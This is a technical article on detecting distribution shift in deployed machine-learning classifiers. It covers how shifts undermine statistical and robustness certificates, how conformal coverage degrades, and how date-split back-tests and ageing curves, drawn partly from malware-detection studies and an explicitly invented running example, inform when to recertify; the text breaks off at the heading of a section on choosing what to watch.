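# Detecting distribution shift in deployed machine-learning systems: change-point detection, validation over time and the decision to recertify

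## What a certificate assumes and how a shift breaks it

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to test a machine-learning system and the data it receives in use. It matters because the evidence for most deployed systems is statistical. A hospital or a bank measures a model's error rate on a sample of cases and, if the rate is low enough, deploys the model, expecting new cases to resemble the sample. They often do for a while, but a change of season or a replaced sensor can make new cases differ from the sample, and the measured error rate may then no longer apply.

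A certificate here is a stated limit on a system's error or other behaviour, backed by a proof or a statistical test and valid only under stated assumptions. Recertifying means gathering new evidence and issuing a new certificate because the old one's assumptions have failed or are in doubt. Change-point detection, a branch of statistics, looks for the moment when a stream of data starts to behave differently. Validation over time means testing a model on data later than its training data. Both help in deciding whether to recertify.

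The running example is a classifier that makes 1,000 decisions a day. A person checks 50 of them, picked at random, against the correct answer. The certificate allows an error rate of up to 10%. The true error rate at certification is 5%, but nobody involved knows this.

### Risk and exchangeability

The risk of a model f is its expected loss. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, write it as R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], where X is the input, Y the correct answer and ℓ a bounded loss. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. The expectation is an average over a distribution of cases, so a classifier's error rate depends on that distribution and may differ between last spring's cases and next winter's. If P is the distribution at certification and Q the distribution in later operation,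 the certificate concerns the risk under P, but the operator wants to know the risk under Q.

The usual assumption linking tested cases to future ones is independent sampling, meaning that every case is a separate draw from the same distribution. Exchangeability is a weaker assumption, which requires only that any reordering of the data be as probable as the original order. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable but not independent, because an ace on the first card makes an ace on the second less likely. Daily temperatures from January to July are neither exchangeable nor independent.

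Exchangeability can also fail because of the operator's own actions. *Conformal Prediction for Causal Effects of Continuous Treatments* (2024) deals with a case where doctors change how they assign doses, which makes new data differ from the calibration data even though the patients are the same as before.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

The usual vocabulary sorts shifts by which part of the joint distribution of X and Y moves.

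- Covariate shift changes the inputs and leaves the relation between input and answer alone. Example: a clinic opens a branch in a town with older residents.
- Label shift changes how common each answer is, while cases with a given answer look the same as before. Example: flu season raises the share of patients who have flu.
- Concept shift changes the relation itself, so that the same input calls for a different answer. Example: a bank tightens its definition of fraud, and a payment it used to accept now counts as fraudulent.

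Real shifts rarely fit just one of these categories. Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that an epidemic changes how common a disease is and, through mutations and partly effective vaccines, also what the disease looks like, so the shift is neither pure label shift nor pure covariate shift. In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) also doubt the covariate assumption, especially where unrecorded factors influence both input and answer. The categories are still useful because different signals reveal different kinds of shift.

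### Harmful and benign shifts

An operator can't tell from a shift's name alone whether to worry. Podkopaev and Ramdas call a shift harmful when R under Q exceeds R under P by more than the tolerance, ε_tol, which is the rise in risk that the operator decided in advance to accept. They call any other shift benign. In the running example the tolerance is five percentage points, so a shift is harmful if it raises the error rate above 10%, the certified limit.

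Suppose a rare class makes up 10% of cases, and a classifier errs on 23% of the rare class and 3% of the common one, for an overall error rate of 5%. Under label shift, the error rate within each class stays the same and only the class proportions change. If the rare class doubles to 20% of cases, the overall error rate rises to 7%, so the shift is real but benign. If the rare class grows beyond 35% of cases, the error rate exceeds 10% and the shift is harmful. If the classifier erred equally often on both classes, changing their proportions would not affect its overall error rate.

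In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) produced benign shifts in simulation. They trained a small neural network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then varied gravity and the pole's length and mass, averaging the results of 100 simulations per setting. In many settings the resulting motions were very unlikely given the training data, yet the pole stayed within its permitted 12 degrees. Stronger gravity did more harm than changes in mass, which did little on average.

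*Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2022) includes an experiment with a harmful covariate shift. The training images showed the digits 0–4 in green and 5–9 in red, and the test images had the colours swapped. The classifier separated the two groups perfectly in training but failed on the test set, because colour had been a better predictor than shape.

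When Q keeps changing, the definition must also specify which risk to compare with the benchmark. Podkopaev and Ramdas use the average risk since deployment, and so does *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026). This keeps the statistics tractable, but the average responds slowly to a late change. If the classifier's risk is 5% for 100 days and then jumps to 15%, the average takes another 100 days to reach 10%.

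Researchers disagree about how to respond to benign shifts. Vovk and colleagues proposed retraining once the data stop looking like independent draws from one distribution, while Podkopaev and Ramdas object that unnecessary alarms cause delay and expense. They seem right about the cost. But although the error rate stays under the limit after a benign shift, the original test no longer shows that it does, so an operator who wants to keep citing the certificate needs some new evidence.

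### What a shift does to four kinds of certificate

#### Robustness proofs for a single input

In the form that Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, use as their starting point, a robustness proof establishes an implication about one input x̄ with correct label ȳ:

‖x̄ − x‖ ≤ ε ⟹ C(x) = ȳ

The certificate is a proof that the classifier C assigns the label ȳ to every x within distance ε of x̄. To prove this, many verification programs replace each nonlinear step of the network with a simpler region that contains it. If the property holds for the larger region, it holds for the network. If it fails there, the counterexample may be an artefact of the approximation, and the program has to refine the approximation and try again. The proof doesn't involve probability, so a distribution shift can't invalidate it for x̄ as long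 as the network's weights stay the same.

A shift can change the share of inputs for which a proof succeeds, because that share is an average over P, like any error rate. Suppose proofs succeed for 80% of clear-weather images and 30% of foggy ones. If 10% of images are foggy, the overall share is 75%. In a month when 50% are foggy, it is 55%, though each individual proof still holds. Under concept shift, the classifier still provably outputs ȳ around x̄, but ȳ is no longer the right answer.

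Wu and colleagues try to make the proofs cover shifts closer to real ones. They replace the ball around x̄ with a set of images from a generative model, a network that has learned from data how a change such as fog alters a picture. The proof then covers every variant the generative model can produce within a stated range. They caution that the guarantee is only as good as the generative model.

#### Statistical bounds on the error rate

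This is the kind of certificate in the running example. The operator collects n checked cases from P, counts the wrong ones, and works out how high the true error rate could be and still plausibly produce so few. The exact binomial test, named after Clopper and Pearson, does this without approximation. Let F(k; n, p) be the probability of at most k errors in n independent cases when each goes wrong with probability p:

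F(k; n, p) = Σ (from i = 0 to k) of C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of n. After E errors, the upper confidence bound is the rate u at which F(E; n, u) equals the failure probability that the operator accepts, here 5%. The system passes if u is at most 10%. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, rest their planning method on an equivalence: u ≤ 0.10 exactly when F(E; n, 0.10) ≤ 0.05. The operator can therefore find the largest passing count before checking a single case.

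For n = 179, F(11; 179, 0.10) is 0.049 and F(12; 179, 0.10) is 0.084, so the system passes with at most 11 wrong answers. A classifier with a true error rate of 5% gets 11 or fewer wrong with probability F(11; 179, 0.05) = 0.81. This agrees with Priye and colleagues, who give 179 as the number of cases needed for an 80% chance of passing. A classifier with a true error rate of exactly 10% would pass 4.9% of the time. At 50 checks a day, checking all 179 cases takes less than four days.

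The number of cases needed for certification depends heavily on how far the true error is below the limit. Priye and colleagues find that certifying fifty groups at once requires 450 cases per group if the true error is 5%, and 13,407 if it is 9%.

The test does not involve Q. The 5% failure probability covers only bad luck in drawing the 179 cases. If the rare class grows to 45% of cases, the error rate is 12%, and the certificate no longer applies to the current cases. Even small differences can matter. Cauchois and colleagues cite Recht and colleagues, who rebuilt the test sets of two standard image benchmarks by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and by more than 11% on ImageNet, with error rates 50–100% higher.

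#### Conformal coverage

Conformal prediction outputs a set of answers instead of one, and the set contains the right answer at a stated rate, say 90%. It needs a score that is high when an answer looks wrong for an input. The operator computes the score of the correct answer in each of the 179 checked cases, sorts the scores, and takes the 162nd smallest as the threshold, because 0.9 × (179 + 1) = 162. For a new case, the prediction set contains every answer that scores at or below the threshold.

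The guarantee requires only exchangeability, with no assumption about the model. If the new case is exchangeable with the 179 old ones, the score of its correct answer is equally likely to have any of the 180 ranks (ties aside), so it falls at or below the threshold with probability at least 162/180, or 90%. But the 90% is an average over cases. Coverage could be 95% on the common class and 45% on the rare one, in which case overall coverage would fall if the rare class became more frequent.

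A shift changes the distribution of scores but leaves the threshold fixed. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) expresses coverage under P and under Q as the values of two cumulative score distributions at that threshold. The loss of coverage is therefore at most the largest vertical gap between the two curves, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a COVID-19 case study, reports distances of 0.68 to 0.96 on the tasks where prediction sets failed catastrophically, so the bound allows almost any loss there. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) bounds the total loss across all coverage levels by the average distance the scores have to move, multiplied by the peak density of the original scores.

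Milder shifts can also reduce coverage. Cauchois and colleagues took nine regression datasets, built intervals with nominal 95% coverage, and reweighted the test cases along the direction in which the inputs varied most. Even small reweightings frequently pushed coverage below 95%, sometimes far below. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) found that coverage on Australian electricity data stayed far below its 90% target for a substantial period.

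Barber and colleagues also proved how much coverage a departure from exchangeability can cost. With Z for the whole sequence of cases, Zⁱ for the same sequence after the new case and the i-th old case trade places, and wᵢ for a weight between 0 and 1 that the operator sets in advance,

coverage loss ≤ Σ wᵢ · d(Z, Zⁱ) / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

Here d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event. For independent cases, each d(Z, Zⁱ) is at most twice the distance between the distributions of the two swapped cases. If that distance is 0.02 for all 179 old cases and all weights are 1, the loss is at most about four percentage points and coverage is at least 86%. Under gradual drift, smaller weights on older cases tighten the bound. If the data are exchangeable, the weights do not reduce coverage.

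Adaptive conformal prediction, a method by Gibbs and Candès, drops the assumption about the data. It loosens the threshold after each miss and tightens it after each hit, so the long-run miss rate converges to its target whatever the data. Lin and colleagues build their safety monitor on this method. With a step size of 0.01 and a target miss rate of 10%, the bound they quote guarantees an average miss rate within one percentage point of the target only after about 9,100 checked cases, or half a year at 50 a day. The guarantee also does not cover the classifier's own error rate, because the method can maintain coverage by enlarging the prediction sets.

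#### Certificates with a shift budget

The last kind allows for shift from the start. Weber and colleagues give the general form:

for every Q with dist(Q, P) ≤ ρ, the risk under Q is at most C(ρ, P)

The radius ρ is the budget. While the distance between the two distributions stays within it, the certificate holds, whatever the shift looks like.

Total variation gives the simplest version. "The classifier is wrong" is an event, so a distance of at most 0.02 can raise the error rate by at most two percentage points. To certify 10% with that budget, the operator needs an upper confidence bound of 8% on the original data. With 179 cases, that allows at most 8 wrong answers, and a classifier with a true error rate of 5% passes 46% of the time instead of 81%. Conformal sets work the same way. For 90% coverage with a budget of 0.05, the operator calibrates for 95% and takes the 171st score. *Robust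 Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) uses a construction of this type, taken from Cauchois and colleagues, to predict failures of robots and aircraft. A total variation budget above 0.10 leaves no usable threshold for 90% coverage.

Weber and colleagues measure the shift by the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. For a classifier with error rate e under P, and a budget that is not too large, the worst error rate within distance ρ is at most

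e + 2(1 − ρ²) · √(ρ²(2 − ρ²)) · √(e(1 − e)) + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − 2e)

With e = 5%, this reaches 10% when ρ is about 0.068. The table applies the formula to the label shift in the running example, where the rare class starts at 10% of cases.

| Share of the rare class | Hellinger distance from P | Worst error rate by the formula | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 16% | 0.063 | 9.6% | 6.2% |
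| 20% | 0.100 | 12.9% | 7% |
| 35% | 0.219 | 26% | 10% |

The bound is loose because the budget covers every shift of the given size, including some far more harmful than a change in the class mix. When Weber and colleagues tested 100,000 randomly shifted class mixes, the bound held but was clearly loose. Those figures were calculated as if the operator knew e exactly. The finite-sample version uses Hoeffding's inequality, whose margin alone is about ten points for 179 cases, so it would need many more checked cases.

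In *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) reject, for shifts to unfamiliar inputs, distances that reach their maximum or become infinite once two distributions stop overlapping. They use the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average amount that cases must move to turn one distribution into the other. Their method adds random noise to every input, and the guarantee covers only the noisy model. With Gaussian noise, accuracy falls by at most five percentage points if the average movement is no more than about one eighth of the noise's standard deviation. The theorem covers only changes to inputs. It treats a changed label as an infinite distance, so it cannot cover concept shift, however large the allowed distance.

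The condition is simple to state but hard to check in operation. The operator never sees Q, only a sample from it, and Weber and colleagues say that estimating such distances from data is largely an open problem. The distance generally concerns inputs and answers jointly, so the 950 unchecked decisions a day can't establish it without the covariate assumption. It also tends to grow with the size of each record. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the noise in an aircraft's height has a standard deviation of 3 feet in the design data and 3.5 feet in operation. The total variation distance is about 0.07 for one reading and at least 0.44 for 100 independent readings taken together, though the aircraft flies no differently. The distance must also stay within the budget in the future. Cauchois and colleagues describe choosing the budget's size as a longstanding problem and their own method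 for it as heuristic, and Lin and colleagues doubt that assuming any bound is realistic.

One solution is to compare a summary of each case instead of the whole case. For conformal sets, the score is enough. For an error rate, the natural summary is whether the classifier was right, and the total variation distance between two such yes-or-no variables equals the difference between the two error rates. Checking the budget then means measuring the error rate in operation, which the operator could have done without a budget.

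### What the running example takes for granted

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend writing such assumptions down as explicit contracts, with the operating conditions and the expected distribution shift among them. For the classifier with its 179 checked cases, the contract would contain at least these:

1. Future cases arrive in the same mix as the cases of the test period, with the same share of hard ones.
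2. The same input still calls for the same answer, and the people who check answers still apply the same standard.
3. The model, the processing of its inputs and its decision threshold stay as they were. Priye and colleagues require the operator to fix everything of this sort, the distribution included, before drawing the test sample.
4. The decisions don't change the cases. Applicants who work out what the classifier rewards will start to send different applications.
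5. The 179 cases were independent random picks, and the operator ran the test once. A classifier exactly at the 10% limit that gets five separate attempts passes at least one of them 22% of the time.

The first assumption is probably the weakest. All the evidence comes from less than four days of operation, so the distribution P behind the certificate is the mix of cases in those days. The binomial test cannot show whether that mix represents a whole year.

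## Testing on later data before deployment

An operator who has kept older cases with their correct answers can run a back-test before deployment. This means picking a past date, training the classifier only on data from before it, and measuring the error on later data. The result gives some indication of how the classifier will do in other months.

### Why shuffling hides drift

K-fold cross-validation is the standard way to estimate a model's error from a fixed set of data. It shuffles the cases and divides them into k equal parts, called folds. It then trains the model on all folds but one, tests it on the remaining fold, and repeats this until every fold has been the test set. The average of the k errors is a good estimate if the cases are exchangeable.

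If the data drift, shuffling them before cross-validation is a problem because the model trains on data recorded after some of its test data. Suppose a new type of fraud appears in September of a year-long archive. With ten folds, about 90% of the new frauds are in the training set when the model is tested on the other 10%. A model trained in August and deployed in September would have had no examples of them. Shuffling also hides changes in the error rate. An error rate of 3% in the first half of the year and 9% in the second averages to 6%, the same as a steady 6%, though an operator would want to treat the two situations very differently.

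Closely spaced records make the problem worse. Chittamuru, Akinturk and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models*, predicted the fuel use of a Canadian icebreaker from about 3.88 million records, taken once a second between August 2024 and June 2025. After a random split, nearly every test record had neighbours in the training set that were only seconds away. Random forest and XGBoost, two methods that combine many decision trees, reached an R² of 0.99 and 0.98, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. When the records were split by date, they scored −0.36 and −0.10. Simple linear models did better under the dated split than under the random one, and even a formula from ship physics beat every tuned tree model that used the same inputs. An operator relying on the random split would therefore have chosen the wrong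 model and underestimated its error. The study covers one ship over less than a year, but a random split will put near-identical records in both sets for any sensor that records faster than conditions change.

A shuffled test is still useful for comparison. The test protocol in *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) includes one random split of the same files, run through the same pipeline, to measure how much access to later data inflates the score.

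### Splitting an archive by date

Suppose an operator has checked cases from January to June and wants to deploy in July. The table lists the main ways to split these cases.

| Procedure | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Single holdout | January–April | May–June |
| Rolling origin, growing window | January–March, then January–April, then January–May | April, then May, then June |
| Rolling origin, sliding window | January–March, then February–April, then March–May | April, then May, then June |
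| Rolling origin with a one-month gap | January–March, then January–April | May, then June |
| Blocked cross-validation | All months except the test month | Each month in turn |

A single holdout estimates the error of one model over the first two months after its training data end. It is simple, but the estimate depends on a single split date. If those two months, May and June, happened to be easy to predict, the estimate is too low, and there is no way to tell from the result.

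Rolling-origin evaluation repeats the test on later data from several dates, or origins, and averages the results. A growing window keeps all past data, so later models train on more data. If the error falls from April to June, the operator can't tell whether the extra data helped or June was easier to predict. *AndroTruth* (2025), a benchmark of Android malware, has an example. One classifier's accuracy was 11.5% with the split at 2020 and 29.9% with the split at 2022, but the later split also gave it more training data and a shorter period to predict. A sliding window drops the oldest month each time it adds a new one. This keeps the amount of training data constant and suits problems where old data make predictions worse.

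With either window, the average estimates next month's error for a system that the operator retrains every month. A certificate normally covers one fixed model. To estimate a fixed model's error over time, the operator has to test each trained model on all the later months, not just the next one.

Blocked cross-validation splits the archive into contiguous blocks without shuffling. Most neighbouring cases stay together, but the model tested on March still trains on April, May and June. The method therefore estimates the error for a month when data from before and after it are available, which suits filling gaps in old records but not predicting next month. A variant called hv-blocked cross-validation also removes the cases next to the test block from the training data.

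There are two reasons to leave a gap between training and test data. First, cases close together in time may be related. Those from 31 March and 1 April, for example, may involve the same patients or the same weather, which makes the first test days too easy. Second, the correct labels can arrive late. If it takes 30 days to find out whether a payment was fraudulent, a classifier deployed on 1 July can be trained only on cases up to the end of May, so its newest training data is already a month old. Testing without a gap would measure the performance of a model trained on more recent data than the operator could have at deployment. The gap should therefore be at least as long as the wait for labels.

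Every other choice must also rely only on data from before the test period. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization* reserves the last weeks of the training period for deciding when to stop training and where to set thresholds, and never uses test weeks for this. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) warns against the common shortcut of saving several versions of a model during training and keeping the one that does best on the test period. This tunes the model to the period meant to represent the future.

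The test should also use only inputs that will be available when the model makes a prediction. Chittamuru and colleagues point out that a ship's speed through the water is unknown before departure. When they replaced it with speed over ground, the share of predictions within 15% of the true fuel use fell from 89–90% to 83%, which is the relevant figure for someone planning a voyage.

### Which procedure comes closest to the later error

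Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, compared eleven procedures for estimating a model's forecasting error. They used 62 real series, including water consumption, stock prices and river flow, and three kinds of artificial series. They set aside the last 30% of each series and used each procedure to estimate the error from the first 70%. Then they retrained the model on all of that 70%, measured its actual error on the remaining 30%, and judged each procedure by how close its estimate came to the actual error.

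The artificial series were all stationary, meaning their statistical properties did not change over time. On these series, cross-validation generally did better than a single holdout, as earlier studies by Bergmeir and colleagues had found. On the real series, repeated holdout had the best average rank. This method picks ten points in time at random, trains on the stretch of data before each and tests on the stretch after it. The single holdout also did well. A statistical test classified 31 of the real series as stationary and 31 as non-stationary. Ordinary shuffled cross-validation ranked first on the stationary series and among the worst on the others.

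For a certificate, whether a procedure overestimates or underestimates the error matters more than how it ranks. Cross-validation tended to underestimate the error, while the procedures that tested on later data tended to overestimate it. An operator who has to stay under a limit would rather overestimate. However, the study covers only forecasts of the next value in a single series, not classification, and the ranks varied a good deal from one series to another.

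Ordinary cross-validation is therefore sound when the cases are exchangeable, or when the operator only wants to know the error on the same mix of periods as in the archive. Bergmeir and colleagues recommended blocked cross-validation for data that are dependent but stationary. Cerqueira and colleagues also describe a study of Twitter messages by Mozetič and colleagues, which found shuffled cross-validation significantly worse than blocked, but no significant difference between the best cross-validation and the dated tests. An operator who worries about drift can't assume the data are stationary, so the dated test is the safer default. Its main drawback is that it leaves less data for training and testing.

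Cerqueira, Oliveira and Roque (2026), in *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting*, studied neural networks that learn from many series at once, using 11 datasets and 10 network designs. They kept 30% of the series out of training to imitate customers or sensors that appear only after deployment. Testing on the later part of known series came closest to the true error, with an average gap of 0.109, against 0.120 to 0.141 for procedures that also tested on unfamiliar series. These gaps are measured relative to the error of a naive forecast that repeats the last season. However, testing on the later part of known series underestimated the true error in 32% of cases, compared with 26% for five-fold cross-validation across series, which also preserved time order.

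A test on later data also needs a margin of safety. If the operator plans to add clinics, it also makes sense to leave whole clinics out of the training data, so that the test covers unfamiliar places and later months together.

The choice between a growing and a sliding window remains partly open. In *Temporal cross-validation impacts multivariate time series subsequence anomaly detection evaluation*, Hespeler, Moriano and colleagues (2025) compared the two for testing models that detect intermittent faults in a vehicle's internal network. Sliding windows gave higher median scores and less variation between folds, especially for deep networks, while random forests stayed stable under both. But a higher score is not necessarily a more accurate estimate of performance. The sensible choice is probably the window the operator will use for retraining.

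### Evidence on how models age

Much of the evidence on how models age comes from malware detection, where attackers keep changing their programs and large public archives of dated samples are available. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) tested two well-known detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. They measured performance by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged apps that are malicious) with recall (the share of malicious apps that are flagged). DREBIN's F1 fell from 0.91 in ten-fold cross-validation to 0.58 when it was trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016. MaMaDroid's fell from 0.83 to 0.32.

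The explanation is that malware comes in families of close variants, and shuffling puts at least one member of almost every family into the training set. In real use, new families appear without warning. The order of the training and test periods also matters. DREBIN still scored 0.76 when trained on later apps and tested on earlier ones.

Pendlebury and colleagues set three conditions for a realistic test:

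1. Every training case is older than every test case.
2. Within each test period, malicious and harmless apps come from the same dates. Otherwise a detector may learn to tell old apps from new ones, for instance by the Android functions they call.
3. The share of malicious apps in the test set matches the share in real use.

The effect of the third condition, a realistic share of malicious apps in the test set, is easy to underestimate. A detector that flags 80% of malicious apps and 2% of harmless ones has an F1 of 0.88 when half of the test apps are malicious, 0.81 when 10% are, and 0.55 when there is one malicious app per 55 harmless ones. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization* uses a test set that is half malware, so it repeats its main measurements at more realistic ratios, including about 1 to 55.

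To compare detectors over time, Pendlebury and colleagues defined the Area Under Time, or AUT. If f(xₖ) is the score in the k-th of N test periods, then

AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) · Σ (from k = 1 to N − 1) of [f(xₖ₊₁) + f(xₖ)] / 2

The average height of the curve over 24 months was 0.58 for DREBIN, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for a deep neural network. DREBIN was better than the network for the first few months and worse afterwards, so the choice between them depends on how long the model has to last. Cross-validation on the same data would have made the two look about equally good.

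Later work has adopted the method. *DRMD* (2025), which applies reinforcement learning to malware detection, follows the three conditions, and *DeepTrust* (2025) describes a competition with training data from 2017–2019 and four dated test rounds from 2020–2022, scored by AUT. In *TESSERACT* (2024), the extended edition of the original work, Kan, McFadden and colleagues enlarged the archive to 259,230 apps and five years. They also tested Windows programs and PDF files and found less pronounced drift, so the Android figures shouldn't be used as a general rate of ageing.

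*AsmRAG* (2026) reports a slower decline for Windows malware. A detector called EMBER scored 0.948 on files from June to September 2023, then 0.936 and 0.922 in the next two periods, and 0.905 on files from June to December 2024. Between the midpoints of the four periods, the score fell by about 0.003 a month throughout. The AUT of this curve is 0.928. A detector with a constant score of 0.928 would have the same AUT but a quite different outlook for 2025, so the operator needs the curve itself to date a certificate.

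Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, measured how models age outside security. They used American school portraits from 1905 to 2013, Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, and the titles and abstracts of scientific papers from 2000 to 2025. They divided each archive into periods. For each period, they trained a model on all the data up to that period and tested it on every period, including earlier ones. The scores form a square table, which they call a temporal drift matrix, and each row is one model's ageing curve. The models that were most accurate on their own period tended to lose accuracy fastest, because they relied on fine details that soon changed. Large pretrained networks, with only a small final part trained on the archive, started with lower accuracy and declined more slowly. As with DREBIN, the best model at certification may not be the best one a year later.

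Tests on later data can still give different results depending on the dataset. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) compared two Android datasets that both met the earlier conditions, using only the years 2014–2018 from each. Five detectors all scored consistently higher on the first dataset than on the second. One difference was that the first counted an app as malware only if at least 15 antivirus engines flagged it, while the second required only 4. The stricter rule may leave only malware that is easy to recognise.

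The datasets also used different dates. One used the date stored in the app's code file, which an attacker can change and which stays the same when old malware reappears years later. The other used the date of the app's first submission to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines. Chow and colleagues compared these submission dates with upload dates on Google Play and found that, for malware from 2023, the two matched no better than random dates would. They recommend upload dates for modelling an app market. For the classifier in the running example, the equivalent is the day it would have had to make its decision, not the day the record was created or archived.

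Chow and colleagues also point out that any test with only one split date is subject to "temporal luck", where an arbitrary choice of date makes a model look good. The remedy is to repeat the test with many split dates and report the spread of results along with the average.

### An ageing curve for the running example

An ageing curve requires archived data from several periods. The review *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) notes that a dataset from a single moment cannot show drift, however it is split.

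Suppose that, besides the 179 cases behind the certificate, the operator has an archive from January 2023 to December 2025, with about 4,500 checked cases per quarter. The operator trains a model on the twelve months ending in December 2023, freezes it, and measures its error rate in each of the next four quarters. The operator then repeats the process, moving the training cut-off forward three months each time. The figures below are invented.

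| Training data end | Months 1–3 | Months 4–6 | Months 7–9 | Months 10–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 6.2% | 6.1% | 7.0% | 9.7% |
| March 2024 | 4.6% | 5.5% | 8.2% | 10.7% |
| June 2024 | 4.0% | 6.7% | 9.2% | 9.1% |
| September 2024 | 5.2% | 7.7% | 7.6% | 8.5% |
| Average of these four | 5.0% | 6.5% | 8.0% | 9.5% |
| December 2024 | 6.6% | 5.9% | 7.5% | 9.4% |

Each row mixes ageing with seasonal effects, so the first model seems not to age for six months, while the second seems to age fast enough to more than double its error rate within a year. In this archive, January to March is always 1.2 points harder than average, and July to September is 1.0 points easier. The first four cut-offs fall in four different seasons, so each column average contains every season once and the seasonal effects cancel, leaving ageing of 1.5 points per quarter. A single holdout would have given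 the operator only one row and no way to notice that it mixed the two effects.

The table also shows how much the error rate normally varies between periods, which the operator needs to know to set the tolerance. A winter quarter adds 1.2 points to the error rate. The last row covers the same seasons as the first, one year later, and the two rows differ by at most 0.5 points. With 4,500 cases per quarter, the standard error of such a difference is about half a point, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The measured rate varies more over shorter periods. For one week with 350 checks, the standard error is 1.2 points at an error rate of 5%.

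Normal variation sets a lower limit on the tolerance. If the operator tolerated a rise of only one point above 5%, the first winter quarter would count as a harmful shift. The certified limit of 10% sets the upper limit, and the running example uses the full five points as its tolerance. This leaves plenty of room for seasonal variation, but ageing alone takes up 4.5 of the five points by the last quarter of the year. The operator can't decide how much extra error is acceptable from variation in the archive alone, because that depends on the consequences of the errors.

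The operator should review the certificate before the model is more than nine months old. The average error rate reaches the 10% limit only after about eleven and a half months, but the operator needs the certificate to hold in winter too, so the review date should be based on the worst quarter. In months 7–9, the worst quarter had an error rate of 9.2% (414 errors in 4,500 cases), and the exact binomial test puts the upper confidence bound at 9.9%, just inside the limit. In months 10–12, one quarter had an error rate of 10.7%, and even the autumn quarter, at 9.7%, had an upper bound of about 10.5%.

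A classifier trained on data up to 31 December 2025 would be due for review by 30 September 2026. Its age is measured from the end of the training data, not from deployment. If answers take a month to arrive and preparation takes another month, the classifier goes live at the beginning of March, seven months before the review is due.

The curve describes the training method, since none of the five models in the table is the one that the operator will deploy. A new model can turn out worse than its predecessors because of bad luck in training or a fault in the latest data, so the final model still has to pass its own test on 179 fresh cases. The back-test estimates how long that result will remain useful, and the operator can later replay the same archive to try out a monitor.

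### Shifts that the archive does not contain

A back-test can only include changes that have already happened, so even a careful one can easily lead to too much confidence. In *A unified machine learning approach to time series forecasting*, Vollmer, Glampson and colleagues (2020) forecast the number of patients arriving at two London emergency departments, using daily records for 2011–2018. Their test covered 730 days, with a sliding training window and forecasts one, three and seven days ahead. The one-day forecasts were off by an average of 14 patients at the hospital with 208 a day and 10 at the one with 106. In June 2020 they wrote that they were confident their results were "robust to data shift", although their records ended in 2018.

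The test days came from before the COVID-19 pandemic, so they could not support that claim for the months in which the paper appeared. The longest forecast was also only a week ahead. Good results over 730 days show that the method works if the training data are always recent, but not how well a model would perform after a year without retraining.

A back-test includes changes that were absent from the model's training data. For example, a malware family that first appeared in 2015 was new to every detector trained on data from 2014. Each training cutoff is followed by a period of such changes, and the curve measures how much they reduce the model's performance. The curve's forecast for next year holds if new changes arrive at a similar rate and with similar severity, which is a weaker assumption than no change at all.

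The table above has 20 entries, but they come from only eight quarters because several models share the same test cases. Even if the operator could remove the effects of ageing and season perfectly, so that these eight quarters and the next one were exchangeable, the next quarter would have a one-in-nine chance of being the worst of the nine. Reducing that chance to 5% would require 19 past quarters, or nearly five years of data. This calculation gives only the chance of a new worst result and puts no limit on how bad that result could be.

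Hindsight also makes tests on archived data less reliable. Even if the model trains only on data from before each cut-off, a person who designs it in 2026 knows what happened in 2024 and may choose inputs that held up well then. The curve of performance over time will then look flatter than it should. The best precaution is to fix the whole training method before looking at the last part of the archive. This works only once, because any change made after looking relies on the same hindsight.

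The archive can't contain shifts that the deployment itself causes, as when applicants adapt to the classifier. The operator can add invented shifts to the test, as in the simulations that changed gravity for the pole-balancing network, or raise the share of the rare class until the error rate reaches 10%. These tests can reveal weak points, but somebody has to think of each shift first, and the tests don't show how likely it is.

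A back-test is therefore more convincing when a model fails than when it passes. A model that exceeds the 10% limit on archived data has failed under conditions that actually occurred, while a pass shows only that the model would have stayed within the limit over the past few years. A new kind of shift may come in the first week after deployment, long before the review date, and only data from live operation can reveal it.

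## Choosing what to watch

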